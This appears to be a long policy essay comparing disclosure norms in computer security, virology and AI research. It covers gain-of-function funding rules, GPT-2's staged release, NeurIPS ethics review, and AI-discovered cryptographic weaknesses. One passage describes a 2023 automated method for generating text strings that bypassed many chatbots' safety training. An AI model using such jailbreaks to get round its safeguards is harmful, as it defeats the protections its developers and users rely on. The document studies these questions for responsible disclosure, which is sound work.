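| Funding pause, October 2014 | Work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals | No regular review, only urgent exceptions | No federal money |
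| Pandemic pathogen framework, 2017 | Creating, moving or using enhanced pathogens likely to spread widely and cause severe disease | Before funding, above the level of the funding agency | No money from the health department if it rejected a project |
| Combined policy, May 2024 | A wider range of dual-use work and of enhanced pathogens | Before funding and during the work | Refusal or loss of funding |
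| Executive order, May 2025 | "Dangerous" gain-of-function research | Suspended until a new policy was ready | Loss of grants and up to five years without new ones |
| Current policy, July 2026 | Seven kinds of outcome in any biological agent, if serious harm to society could follow | Before funding, then at least once a year | Funding ban, with the same five-year maximum penalty |

The 2014 pause came after staff at government laboratories shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1. None of these incidents involved engineered pandemic viruses, but they made it harder to argue that the best laboratories could handle such viruses safely. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, adopted a framework with eight criteria for reviewing projects.

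The most important of those criteria, according to Epstein, required reviewers to judge that the pathogen a project would create was a credible source of a future pandemic. He calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a virus would never arise outside the laboratory, studying it offers little protection, and making it creates a new danger. The May 2024 policy dropped this principle without explanation, although it still required the benefits to justify the risks.

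Scientists otherwise received the 2024 policy fairly well. It was narrower than an earlier proposal, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), which reproduced a *Science* report. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, gave it an A minus in an article by Zimmer and Mueller (2024), though he regretted how little the public would learn about the risky projects.

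The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, but they took more than a year.

*Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026) replaced the 2024 rules and the earlier ones listed above. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. A single independent board must review any project that might fall into that category and advise whether the agency can fund it. Scientists must decide for themselves whether their proposal needs this review and confirm their answer in writing. If funded work unexpectedly falls into the banned category, they must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

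The ban applies only to federally funded research. Institutions that receive federal money must also report relevant work they do with private funds, but for everyone else the safeguards are voluntary. The ban does not cover purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns.

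The new policy is in force as of December 2026, but its review system has been slow to start. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a July notice, kept projects that officials had already flagged on hold until the agency had its own instructions, which were due by 17 November. Harvard Medical School was still telling staff to watch for them in *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries as late as 16 November.

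### Reviewing work before it starts

In its March 2012 findings, the board wrote that scientists should identify dual-use problems early in the research, not when a manuscript is ready for publication. The board had just spent several months dealing with such problems at the manuscript stage.

A scientist whose grant application fails a safety review loses a plan and some weeks of writing, and she can propose something else. If the same decision came two years later, she would lose the results, and a doctoral student might lose the main chapter of a thesis. Both would have strong reasons to dispute the risk, and their colleagues would sympathise. Early reviewers also have more choices. The department approved the first two projects assessed under the 2017 framework, both with changes meant to raise the benefits and lower the risks. Reviewers of a finished paper can ask for cuts or refuse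 to print it, but they can't redesign the experiment, and by then the authors and their assistants already know how the work was done.

American rules are much stronger at the funding stage than at publication. Under the 2026 policy, a scientist who fails to recognise and report dangerous gain-of-function research can lose five years of federal support. At publication, the government says only that journals "should consider" special procedures for risky papers, and authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks. Officials can keep some influence over publication through funding agreements, which can include conditions on how scientists share information, such as telling a journal about the risks before submitting a paper. But the policy has no procedure for deciding what scientists may publish when a result is unexpected, which is also when they have the most to lose by withholding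 it.

Review at the funding stage can't replace a check before publication. The California team found its toxin while investigating an illness, so no panel assessing a grant application could have foreseen it. Privately funded work like the horsepox project may also reach a journal before any official has seen it.

Putting the review first gives applicants an incentive to answer "no" on the form, because they know that an honest "yes" may bring months of delay. In seven years under the 2017 framework, only four projects reached departmental review. The department approved two, funded only the safer parts of the third, and refused the fourth. Yet in a survey that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 biosafety staff said their institutions did research that might create pathogens of the kind the framework covered. Several may have worked at the same institution, and some probably misunderstood the definition.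 Epstein concludes that either the respondents didn't know what the rules covered or most of the relevant work was escaping review, and finds neither reassuring.

The 2026 policy lets the independent board audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. That should make a false answer riskier, but it won't help much with borderline cases, where a scientist can sincerely believe whichever answer is more convenient.

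### What virologists object to

Many virologists object that nobody can know what an experiment will produce before doing it, and that if they could, they wouldn't need to do it. They thought it made no sense for the 2014 pause and several other rules to cover work "reasonably anticipated" to have dangerous results. Epstein sensibly answers that any rule meant to prevent a dangerous experiment has to rely on a forecast. The 2024 policy made the standard a little clearer by applying it to outcomes that experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood", and the 2026 policy uses almost the same definition. Two experts could still disagree about what counts as non-trivial.

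The complaint about vague wording is harder to answer. When the 2025 order came out, experts worried that it could stop useful, low-risk studies, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order. After the full policy appeared, he told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the way officials applied it could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy was intended to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research.

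Officials could make the rules more predictable by returning to a list of named pathogens, but lists leave gaps, as horsepox showed. A rule based on what an experiment might produce can cover a virus nobody thought to list, but it requires more judgement, so scientists have less idea in advance whether their work is allowed. Published examples of past decisions would help. The new board must report on its recommendations every year, although it can leave out anything sensitive.

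Delay is the objection with the clearest evidence. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remained on hold under the new policy. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is usually treatable. The government wants its board to finish each review within 90 days where practicable, which is also a traditional deadline for disclosing software vulnerabilities. But scientists who have already waited more than a year have little reason to rely on that target.

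Scientists have argued since at least 2014 about whether the benefits of this research justify its risks. That year the Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had measured the risks and benefits and compared them with those of safer methods. Another group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that laboratories could do such work safely and that its benefits were too unpredictable to measure accurately. Epstein accepts the argument about unpredictable benefits for most basic research, where failure wastes only money and effort, but rejects it where an accident could start a pandemic, because an unmeasured benefit could then justify any risk.

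The American Society for Microbiology made a similar case for the research in 2026. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported the society's warning that closing down broadly defined areas of research would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead. Better laboratories would make accidents less likely, but they wouldn't stop a reader from misusing a published method.

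Some virologists also fear that strict or unpredictable rules will drive people out of the field. Nobody seems to have counted how many have left for this reason, so there is little evidence for the worry, but it is plausible, especially for junior researchers. By mid-November 2026, a project stopped in the summer of 2025 had been idle for more than half of a two-year postdoctoral contract. A senior professor can usually work on another project meanwhile, but a postdoctoral researcher may have to apply for the next job without a paper.

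## Do the security and virology models fit AI research?

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of mostly coherent text. It released the smallest of four versions and a paper on how it had built the model, but withheld the three larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news, fake reviews and abuse. OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term that *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* traces to computer security. In May it said it would release the larger versions in stages to give people time to study each one.

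*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews, reports that OpenAI staff acted partly out of fear of misuse and partly to set a precedent. One senior staff member thought that if researchers didn't start changing their publication habits while the idea still seemed like a joke, they wouldn't be ready when it mattered. The staff also knew that Google was working on similar models and wanted to raise the issue first.

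Other researchers used ideas from computer security to argue against OpenAI. In late May, a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI published Grover, a similar model built to write fake news so that others could learn to detect it. The team also withheld its largest version at first, but sent it to researchers who asked by email. The lead author, Rowan Zellers, checked them by searching their names on Google. He thought the greater danger was leaving researchers unable to study such models before attackers built their own. Aaron Gokaslan and another master's student at Brown University rebuilt the full GPT-2 and released it that August. Gokaslan objected that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month.

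Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June that he had rebuilt the largest version of GPT-2 and would release it unless someone changed his mind. Google had given him free computing time. He told Shevlane that OpenAI had made the model mysterious, and that "it was much cooler to do something scary". He decided not to release his version. Students normally get little credit for copying a published model, but copying this one was newsworthy because OpenAI had refused to release it.

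OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019 and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success, because attackers had to wait four to seven months longer to download a model of that quality. The feared flood of machine-written news did not visibly appear, even once anyone could download the model. Propagandists did use later models. In May 2024 OpenAI reported closing accounts linked to five covert influence operations, and said that none had gained much of an audience through its services. OpenAI seems to have foreseen the kind of misuse but overestimated how much GPT-2 would contribute to it. Some misuse may have gone unnoticed, since machine-written text is hard to recognise.

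OpenAI lost little credit by delaying GPT-2's release, because it published the paper on the first day and held back only the larger models. But the announcement annoyed other researchers, many of whom saw GPT-2 as a small advance on existing work. Shevlane explains that a powerful new ability brings both credit and risk, so a laboratory that warns about its own model also seems to be claiming a breakthrough.

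### What publication gives attackers and defenders

Shevlane and Allan Dafoe wrote *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* partly in response to the GPT-2 dispute. They thought both sides had borrowed conclusions from computer security without checking whether the same conditions held in AI. Their framework compares how much a publication would help people cause harm with how much it would help others prevent it.

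How much publication helps attackers depends partly on whether they would otherwise discover the knowledge themselves or learn it from other attackers. Researchers often add that another team will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think authors should ignore this argument and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This reasoning applies even when a careful team expects a rival to publish, but the team would still lose credit by waiting.

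Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. Some never look at research papers, and some papers leave out equipment or skills that an attacker would need. Publication therefore makes the most difference to people who are capable enough to apply a result but could not have discovered it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on which layers of a result the authors release. Defensive research can help attackers too, for example when a detector's design shows them how to avoid it.

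Defenders, too, may already know about the problem or be unable to use the paper. Whether publication helps them also depends on how many more people will look for a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread. A website's owner can fix a flaw for every visitor at once, but a weakness in door locks may last until someone replaces the locks in each building.

The computer scientist Matt Blaze published a weakness of that kind in 2003. He showed how someone with an ordinary key to one door in a large building could work out the master key to every door. Blaze wrote that the only completely effective remedy was to replace the whole system. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing a flaw usually leads to a patch.

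Shevlane and Dafoe's framework covers only deliberate misuse and protection against it. A paper that helps attackers more than defenders could still be worth publishing for its other benefits, such as medical progress or letting outsiders see what a laboratory is doing. Shevlane and Dafoe also don't assign weights to the factors, so two careful people could use the framework and reach different conclusions.

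### Why AI looked different from software

A software patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and can spread automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI misuse is often harder to stop because it exploits ordinary human habits. Their example was a 2019 fraud in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice by phone. Recognising people by their voices is a useful habit, and no software update can stop it.

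They were also doubtful about detecting AI-generated content. When the Grover team filtered out the articles its detector could recognise, the remaining ones were harder to catch unless the team retrained the detector on them. Attackers could filter their own output this way with any detector they obtained. A system that detected fake voices would also have to monitor private calls, and would sometimes raise false alarms about real people.

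Finally, Shevlane and Dafoe thought that few people outside AI research could have come up with the insights, whereas likely defenders such as Facebook employed many AI researchers. Attackers would then learn more from publication than defenders would. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security overall in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

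Some of these conditions have changed since 2020. Many of the most capable models now run on their developers' own servers, so a developer can change a model for all its users at once, as a website's owner can. This strengthens the case for coordinated disclosure. But nobody can recall or repair every downloaded copy of a model, and a fixed version helps only those who choose to use it.

AI tools have also changed who falls in the Goldilocks zone. A coding agent can help someone with little skill apply a paper, which brings less skilled people into the zone. It can also help a skilled attacker find a flaw without the paper, as Silvanovich argues about software, which takes some skilled attackers out of the zone. These changes favour publishing fixable flaws quickly, because secrecy delays attackers less. They also make it riskier to publish a complete method that nobody can defend against.

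AI companies also use their models to look for flaws in other people's software. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) announced a policy for reporting such flaws, a practice the company expected to become necessary as AI grew more capable. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) includes flaws found by AI agents. The security model fits these cases well because these are ordinary software flaws, even though an AI found them.

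Faked voices pose much the same problem. A company can tell its staff to call back before sending money, but every company and every family has to take this precaution for itself.

### The two models compared

| | Software security | Virology |
|---|---|---|
| Who hears first | The vendor, or a coordinator such as CERT/CC | The funder if reviewers foresee the danger, otherwise editors and expert advisers |
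| Who can fix the problem | Usually the vendor, with a patch | Often nobody, or only the makers of a treatment or vaccine |
| Length of delay | Usually up to 90 days, agreed in advance | No standard period: roughly four to six months after the US board's advice for the H5N1 papers, and until a treatment existed for the botulinum sequence |
| Who decides | The finder, within limits set by custom, contracts and sometimes courts | Funders before the work, then authors and journals |
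| How authors keep credit | Dated reports, CVE records, advisories and a later paper | A journal holds their place, or they publish without the most sensitive detail |
| What happens to those who refuse | The finder publishes a flaw the vendor won't fix, and a finder who publishes early may lose a bounty | US-funded scientists can lose federal money for up to five years, but authors can take a rejected paper to another journal |

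Security researchers can agree on a publication date because they usually expect a fix. Virologists often can't expect one, so their rules work best before anyone has a result to publish. How well either model fits an AI result depends mainly on whether someone can fix the problem.

### Flaws in AI models

The security model fits best when a researcher finds a flaw in one company's model, such as a way to make its chatbot reveal private data. The company can investigate and change the model on its servers while the researcher waits to publish. It is harder to agree on what counts as a flaw. In *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2026) studied AI vendors' bug bounty and disclosure policies, considering jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) and hallucination (a model making things up) as well as familiar problems such as data leakage.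 When a risk is inherent to a feature, the company has no separate fault to remove. For example, a chatbot may be able to write a convincing fraudulent email because it writes well.

A flaw shared by many models is harder to handle because the finder has to contact several companies, and one company's fix may reveal the flaw to everyone else. In July 2023, a team led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published an automated way to find strings of text that bypassed many chatbots' safety training. The team developed the strings on openly available models, but some also worked on commercial ones. They warned the main companies before publishing. The companies could block the published strings, but anyone with the method could generate more. As with Spectre and Meltdown, coordination gave the companies advance warning, but it did much less to help them fix the flaw.

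Over decades, security researchers have set up coordinators and a shared catalogue of flaws. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and 33 co-authors from machine learning, law, security, social science and policy called for something similar in AI. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, summarises the proposal as better protection for outside researchers, better reporting, and better coordination among those who need to know about a flaw. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for others, backed the idea and stressed the need for standard reports, partly because flaws can carry over from one AI system to another.

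Companies and researchers have since put parts of this into practice. HackerOne launched a legal framework for AI testing on 20 January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). Organisations that adopt it promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers, to exempt them from some restrictive terms of service, and to support them if someone else brings a claim over authorised work. But Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* notes that the promise covers only systems the organisation owns or controls. A researcher who tests a shared flaw on five companies' models would need all five to adopt the framework.

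The reporting system for AI flaws is at an earlier stage. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* presents FLARE-AI, a working demonstration of a system for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Its developers, who had earlier tried out their ideas with hundreds of people testing AI systems at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, want it to cover safety problems as well as security flaws. If AI companies used a system like this, a dated report could support a researcher's claim to a discovery, as a CVE record does. For now, an AI researcher who reports a flaw privately relies much more on the company to acknowledge it.

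### Dangerous methods and biological design tools

Suppose a doctoral student finds a training method that gives a small, cheap model a dangerous skill that previously required a large, expensive one. She has no vendor to warn, because the method works as intended. If she tells other developers, they may use it, and they can't patch the models that attackers will train. She wouldn't know when it was safe to publish the method, which is the part of her work that would earn her credit.

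Virology seems the closer model, but its strongest safeguard is review before funding, which might not have flagged the student's project because it may have been ordinary research on making models cheaper. Progress in AI also tends to come in small steps. Shevlane gives the example of backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's weights during training. A 1986 paper introduced it to the field, but it gained its current importance only after researchers combined it with other techniques and far more computing power. A reviewer of that paper could not have listed the procedure's eventual uses.

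Physicists faced a similar problem with nuclear fission in 1939. Leo Szilard, who feared a Nazi bomb, persuaded colleagues at Columbia University to send new results to *Physical Review*, which would record when they arrived but delay printing them. Authors could use those dates to settle later disputes over who was first. The scheme failed when a French team that had not agreed to wait published the key result in *Nature*. The journal's record could protect authors' credit only against rivals who had also agreed to wait.

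A biological design tool, an AI model that proposes new proteins or other biological molecules, needs parts of both the security and virology models. The possible harm resembles that in virology, but the current US ban on dangerous research mostly leaves out purely computational work. A user who wants to make a designed protein usually has to order DNA, and many DNA suppliers screen their orders, so the tool's developers can warn suppliers about gaps in screening. The 2025 protein-design paper showed that screening software could miss AI-redesigned toxins, and the researchers worked with suppliers on an update before publishing. The update caught many more of the designs, though not all. The security model therefore works for the gap in screening, but it is less help in deciding whether to release the design tool.

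### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

Some reformers have tried to change how all AI researchers publish, without separating these kinds of result. Partnership on AI studied biosecurity and cybersecurity before making six recommendations in 2021. It asked researchers to report more about their work, including its purpose, possible consequences and use of computing power, and to discuss consequences routinely. It asked research leaders to review possible consequences earlier and to commend researchers who identify harmful ones. It asked conferences and journals to make engagement with consequences part of peer review, and to set up a separate process to evaluate papers for risk.

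The recommendation for earlier review follows the main lesson from virology. The recommendation to commend people who identify harm changes researchers' rewards most directly, but a manager's praise is unlikely to help a researcher get another job as much as a paper would. None of the six recommendations sets a standard delay or lets authors keep priority for a method they withhold. The organisation also warned that its proposals could create perverse incentives and a false sense of security.

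### What conference reviewers have flagged

NeurIPS had already begun a trial of ethics review in 2020. Researchers had criticised several papers from the previous year, including one on generating a person's face from a recording of their voice. The organisers asked authors to add a statement of their work's broader impact, including possible harms. Reviewers could flag papers for ethics specialists to examine.

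| Year | Submissions | Flagged or sent for ethics review | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 | 4 |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 1 |
| 2022 | 10,411 | 362 or 419 | Not reported |
| 2023 | 12,345 | 395 | Not reported |

These figures leave out the separate track for datasets and benchmarks, which began in 2021. In 2020 only papers that were likely to be accepted went to ethics review, so the jump the following year largely reflects a change in procedure. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) gives the higher figure for 2022, and NeurIPS (2023) gives the lower one. No comparable counts seem to be public for 2024 onwards. Submissions reached 21,575 by 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

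In the two years with known outcomes, organisers rejected five of about 18,600 papers on ethical grounds. In 2021, they also required changes to eight other papers and accepted all eight. It is unclear how many of the flagged papers contained hazardous techniques. The largest category in 2023 was discrimination and bias, with 122 papers. The privacy and security category, with 91 papers, included concerns such as whether people had consented to the use of their data.

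Reviewers also disagreed about which papers to flag. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that the conference sent 882 papers to two committees each. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Some reviewers flagged papers simply because they disliked them. Organisers resorted to searching submissions for keywords to find problems reviewers had missed. A process this inconsistent can't reliably catch a dangerous method, though it can prompt useful discussion.

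The 2026 rules borrow directly from computer security. NeurIPS (2026) tells authors who expose a security flaw to follow the system owner's disclosure procedures, and says models with a high risk of misuse should come with safeguards. The disclosure rule addresses a problem that Bengio and colleagues found to be common in 2021, when authors attacked systems in public use without properly warning their owners. The conference also refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal.

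The rules give much less help to the student with a dangerous training method. They tell authors to provide enough information for others to reproduce their results, which she could hardly do while leaving out the main step. They also let authors post preprints before review, so an author could have published the method and claimed priority before the main ethics review, which ran from 6 to 20 July in 2026. Ethics reviewers only advise. The programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases, but NeurIPS (2026) told prospective ethics reviewers that the process was not meant to punish anyone.

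### How ethics rules change what authors write

Impact statements gave authors a new reason to be cautious. An academic told Shevlane that authors want to avoid anything that might annoy a reviewer, so they stick to uncontroversial subjects such as climate change and unemployment. Other interviewees expected company lawyers and publicists to check the statements, since a journalist could turn a frank admission into a headline.

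In a paper submitted to ICLR 2022, the authors wrote that their work could help people build artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), and that such a system might escape human control. A reviewer complained that the statement lacked nuance and asked for the specific implications of this paper. The authors then replaced this concern with a statement that they could not foresee any negative social impact. The request was reasonable, since one paper was unlikely to produce such a system, but readers learned less from the revised statement about what worried the authors.

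Shevlane also found that reviewers tended to focus on problems that authors could fix by rewriting. One 2021 paper described a way to identify chess players from their style of play, which might also be used to identify people from their writing. The authors kept the method the same but added an ethics section arguing that researchers should study such methods in harmless settings first, and the organisers then accepted the paper. For a paper on headbands that record brain activity, the ethics review focused on data protection rather than on how people might eventually use the technology.

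Rejection would be a stronger sanction, but Shevlane argues that organisers can't use it often without turning researchers against the conference. The papers that do most to advance AI are also the ones conferences most want to publish. In 2020, NeurIPS gave a best paper award to the paper on GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, even though the model raised serious concerns about misuse and bias and OpenAI had delayed the paper because it worried about speeding up the field.

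Shevlane's evidence is several years old and comes from interviews and a small selection of reviews, so it can't show how common these reactions are now. NeurIPS has replaced the separate impact statement with a checklist, and in its 2026 handbook it tells reviewers to reward authors for being open about possible harms. But a discussion of harms in the main text now counts towards the nine-page limit, so a long one leaves less room for results.

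Conference ethics review may have had more influence outside the conferences. Luccioni and colleagues report that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford started their own ethics reviews, partly to help decide which projects to approve, and cited the NeurIPS process as one reason.

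## What do AI companies do with results they judge too dangerous to publish?

Universities judge researchers largely on work that outsiders can read, but an AI company can reward work that only a few of its managers have seen. It can raise a researcher's salary, give her shares or put her in charge of a bigger team. Shares also give her a financial reason to keep the company's methods secret, because they may be worth more if competitors can't copy those methods. A company that withholds a hazardous method therefore often protects its business at the same time.

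A company therefore loses less than a university does by withholding results, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it is keeping a training method from criminals or from competitors. These two motives can also lead to different decisions. A company may hide a harmless result because it would help a rival, or publicise a dangerous one because it makes a model look impressive.

### Publication rules at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

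In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now", referring to the 2017 papers in which Google introduced the design behind today's language models.

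DeepMind also held back research that showed Google's models performing worse than others, and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Poor results for Google's models are embarrassing but not obviously hazardous. The scientists who described this were unnamed and some had left the company, so their accounts are better evidence that the publication rules had tightened than of why managers stopped a particular paper.

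Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine-learning systems, had made a similar complaint under his own name a month earlier. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) explained why he was leaving DeepMind after seven years to join Anthropic. He believed that research on security flaws in machine learning should be open by default, and that scientists should write papers without publicity or legal hedging. He wrote that DeepMind's leaders disagreed and that getting papers approved had become considerably harder. He had kept publishing only by forcing papers through, regardless of the rules. He kept the details of his complaints private, so readers can't judge whether safety played any part in the delays.

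Carlini expected Anthropic to keep its methods for training the best models private but to publish safety research, because safety should not be a competitive advantage. He admitted that he had received some special treatment and did not know whether anyone else would get the same assurances. He had planned to stay for a year but was still there in mid-2026. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, relayed a report that Carlini was among the Anthropic staff meeting the US Commerce Department.

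The biologists in Stern's study accepted lower pay for scientific freedom, and Carlini changed employers for it. If strict rules drive out the people who most want to publish, those who remain will be more comfortable with secrecy. That could help a company protect hazardous methods, but it would also leave fewer people to object when managers suppress a finding for commercial reasons.

DeepMind does not seem to have announced since then that it has relaxed its rules. In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Google was overhauling DeepMind's research strategy. Most of the scientists who wrote the original papers on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, had moved to other work within the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. That report covers what scientists work on rather than what they may publish, but people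 who move from science to products will probably write fewer papers.

### An attack on a signature scheme nobody used

Anthropic faced three decisions in 2026 about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and confirms who sent it. On 28 July it published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. HAWK was a candidate in a contest run by NIST, the US standards agency, to find signatures that quantum computers could not forge.

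HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from one researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. The attack reduced the estimated work of breaking a small version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, about 67 million times fewer. Larger versions remained impractical to break.

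The company showed the attack to HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. It then published the full method with working code. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so it did not have to be replaced. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, explained in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026) that doubling the key size would restore the lost security but reduce HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction. The designers withdrew HAWK from the contest.

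Keeping this attack secret would probably have achieved little. Green noted that it extended well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Daan van Gent, a cryptographer, had been working on an attack with a colleague when they were in effect scooped by a company using an AI model. In hindsight, he thought they had been one modest step short. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) adds that a person reached similar results later that week. If that person had already seen Anthropic's announcement, their results are weaker evidence that the attack would soon have come out anyway.

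### An attack nobody could carry out

On 30 November Anthropic published a collection of results on lattice cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and some problems about lattices with many dimensions seem hard even for quantum computers. Two of NIST's new post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on such problems being hard. Post-quantum cryptography is meant to replace older systems before large quantum computers can break them.

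Anthropic had shared the results with several outside cryptographers on 16 November. They belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), whose assessment appeared on the day of publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the most prominent result is a new quantum attack on certain structured lattices, which are built from repeating blocks. If *n* is the size of each block and the number of blocks stays fixed, the number of steps grows as

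*n*^(O(log *n*))

The O stands for an unspecified constant multiple. This kind of growth, called quasi-polynomial, is eventually faster than any fixed power of *n* but much slower than exponential growth such as 2^*n*. Cryptographers had expected larger blocks to add far more security than this.

The attack is less practical than the formula suggests, because the formula's unspecified constant multiplies the exponent and increases with the number of blocks. Without that constant, and with logarithms to base 2, the formula gives 256^8, or 2^64, steps for the blocks of size 256 that both standards use, the same as the old estimate for small HAWK. CIRG estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the standards. Larger versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA also gain security from additional blocks of the same size, so an attack that scales well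 with block size does not directly weaken them.

Unlike HAWK, post-quantum cryptography was already in wide use. A British official said it protected about 70% of UK internet traffic (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Anthropic published anyway because nobody could use the attack, and publishing gave cryptographers time to look for stronger versions and prepare alternatives. CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, so publishing carried some risk, though an improved version would still need a large quantum computer.

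### Weaknesses in cryptography people use

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch can't remove them. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, the exact dates of discovery and the names of the affected algorithms.

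The companies say the new post-quantum standards don't share these weaknesses, so users can protect themselves by switching, but every organisation has to replace its own systems. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that a US executive order in June had given federal agencies until 2035 to finish switching, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

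| | HAWK attack | Lattice papers | Weaknesses in current cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | None | Wide and growing | Wide |
| Severity | Halved the effective key size | Far beyond any practical attack | Undisclosed, with "no immediate threat" to the public according to officials |
| Remedy | Larger keys or withdrawal | None needed yet, but alternatives would help | Replacement, which may take years |
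| Private notice | To the designers, four to eight weeks before publication | To outside cryptographers, two weeks before publication | To the US government, on an undisclosed date |
| What the public received | Full method and code | Full papers | The existence of the weaknesses |

Anthropic published the lattice papers, so wide deployment alone was not enough to make it withhold a result. The two companies seem to have withheld their methods because an attack might work against systems that people could not replace quickly. But severity and the available remedy both differed between these cases, so we can't tell from them how much each mattered. Outsiders also can't verify how severe the withheld weaknesses are.

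The joint statement gives no date for publishing the methods, and it may be hard to choose one. The US National Security Agency warned that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later. If the weaknesses affect encryption, publishing the method could expose that data even after everyone has switched to new standards. The usual 90-day wait in software security is based on the assumption that a fix ends most of the danger, but recorded secrets remain at risk until nobody cares about them any more. If the weaknesses affect only digital signatures, publication could become safe much sooner.

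### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

CIRG has 21 members, most of them at universities. Four list a company among their affiliations, but CIRG says all serve in a personal capacity. They advise on how to disclose a break in cryptography, inform the people it affects, and make systems easier to repair or replace. Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced the group in late November amid online rumours that AI had broken widely used encryption. He then clarified that it was independent and not an Anthropic group, Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*.

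In its first statement, on the lattice papers, CIRG advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography and to choose the highest security level their systems could support. It encouraged them to combine schemes based on different mathematics and to build systems that would let them replace a scheme quickly. It also urged AI companies to report what they had tried to break, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent. Failed attacks are useful to defenders because a scheme that survives a serious AI search deserves more confidence, but academic careers seldom reward such negative results.

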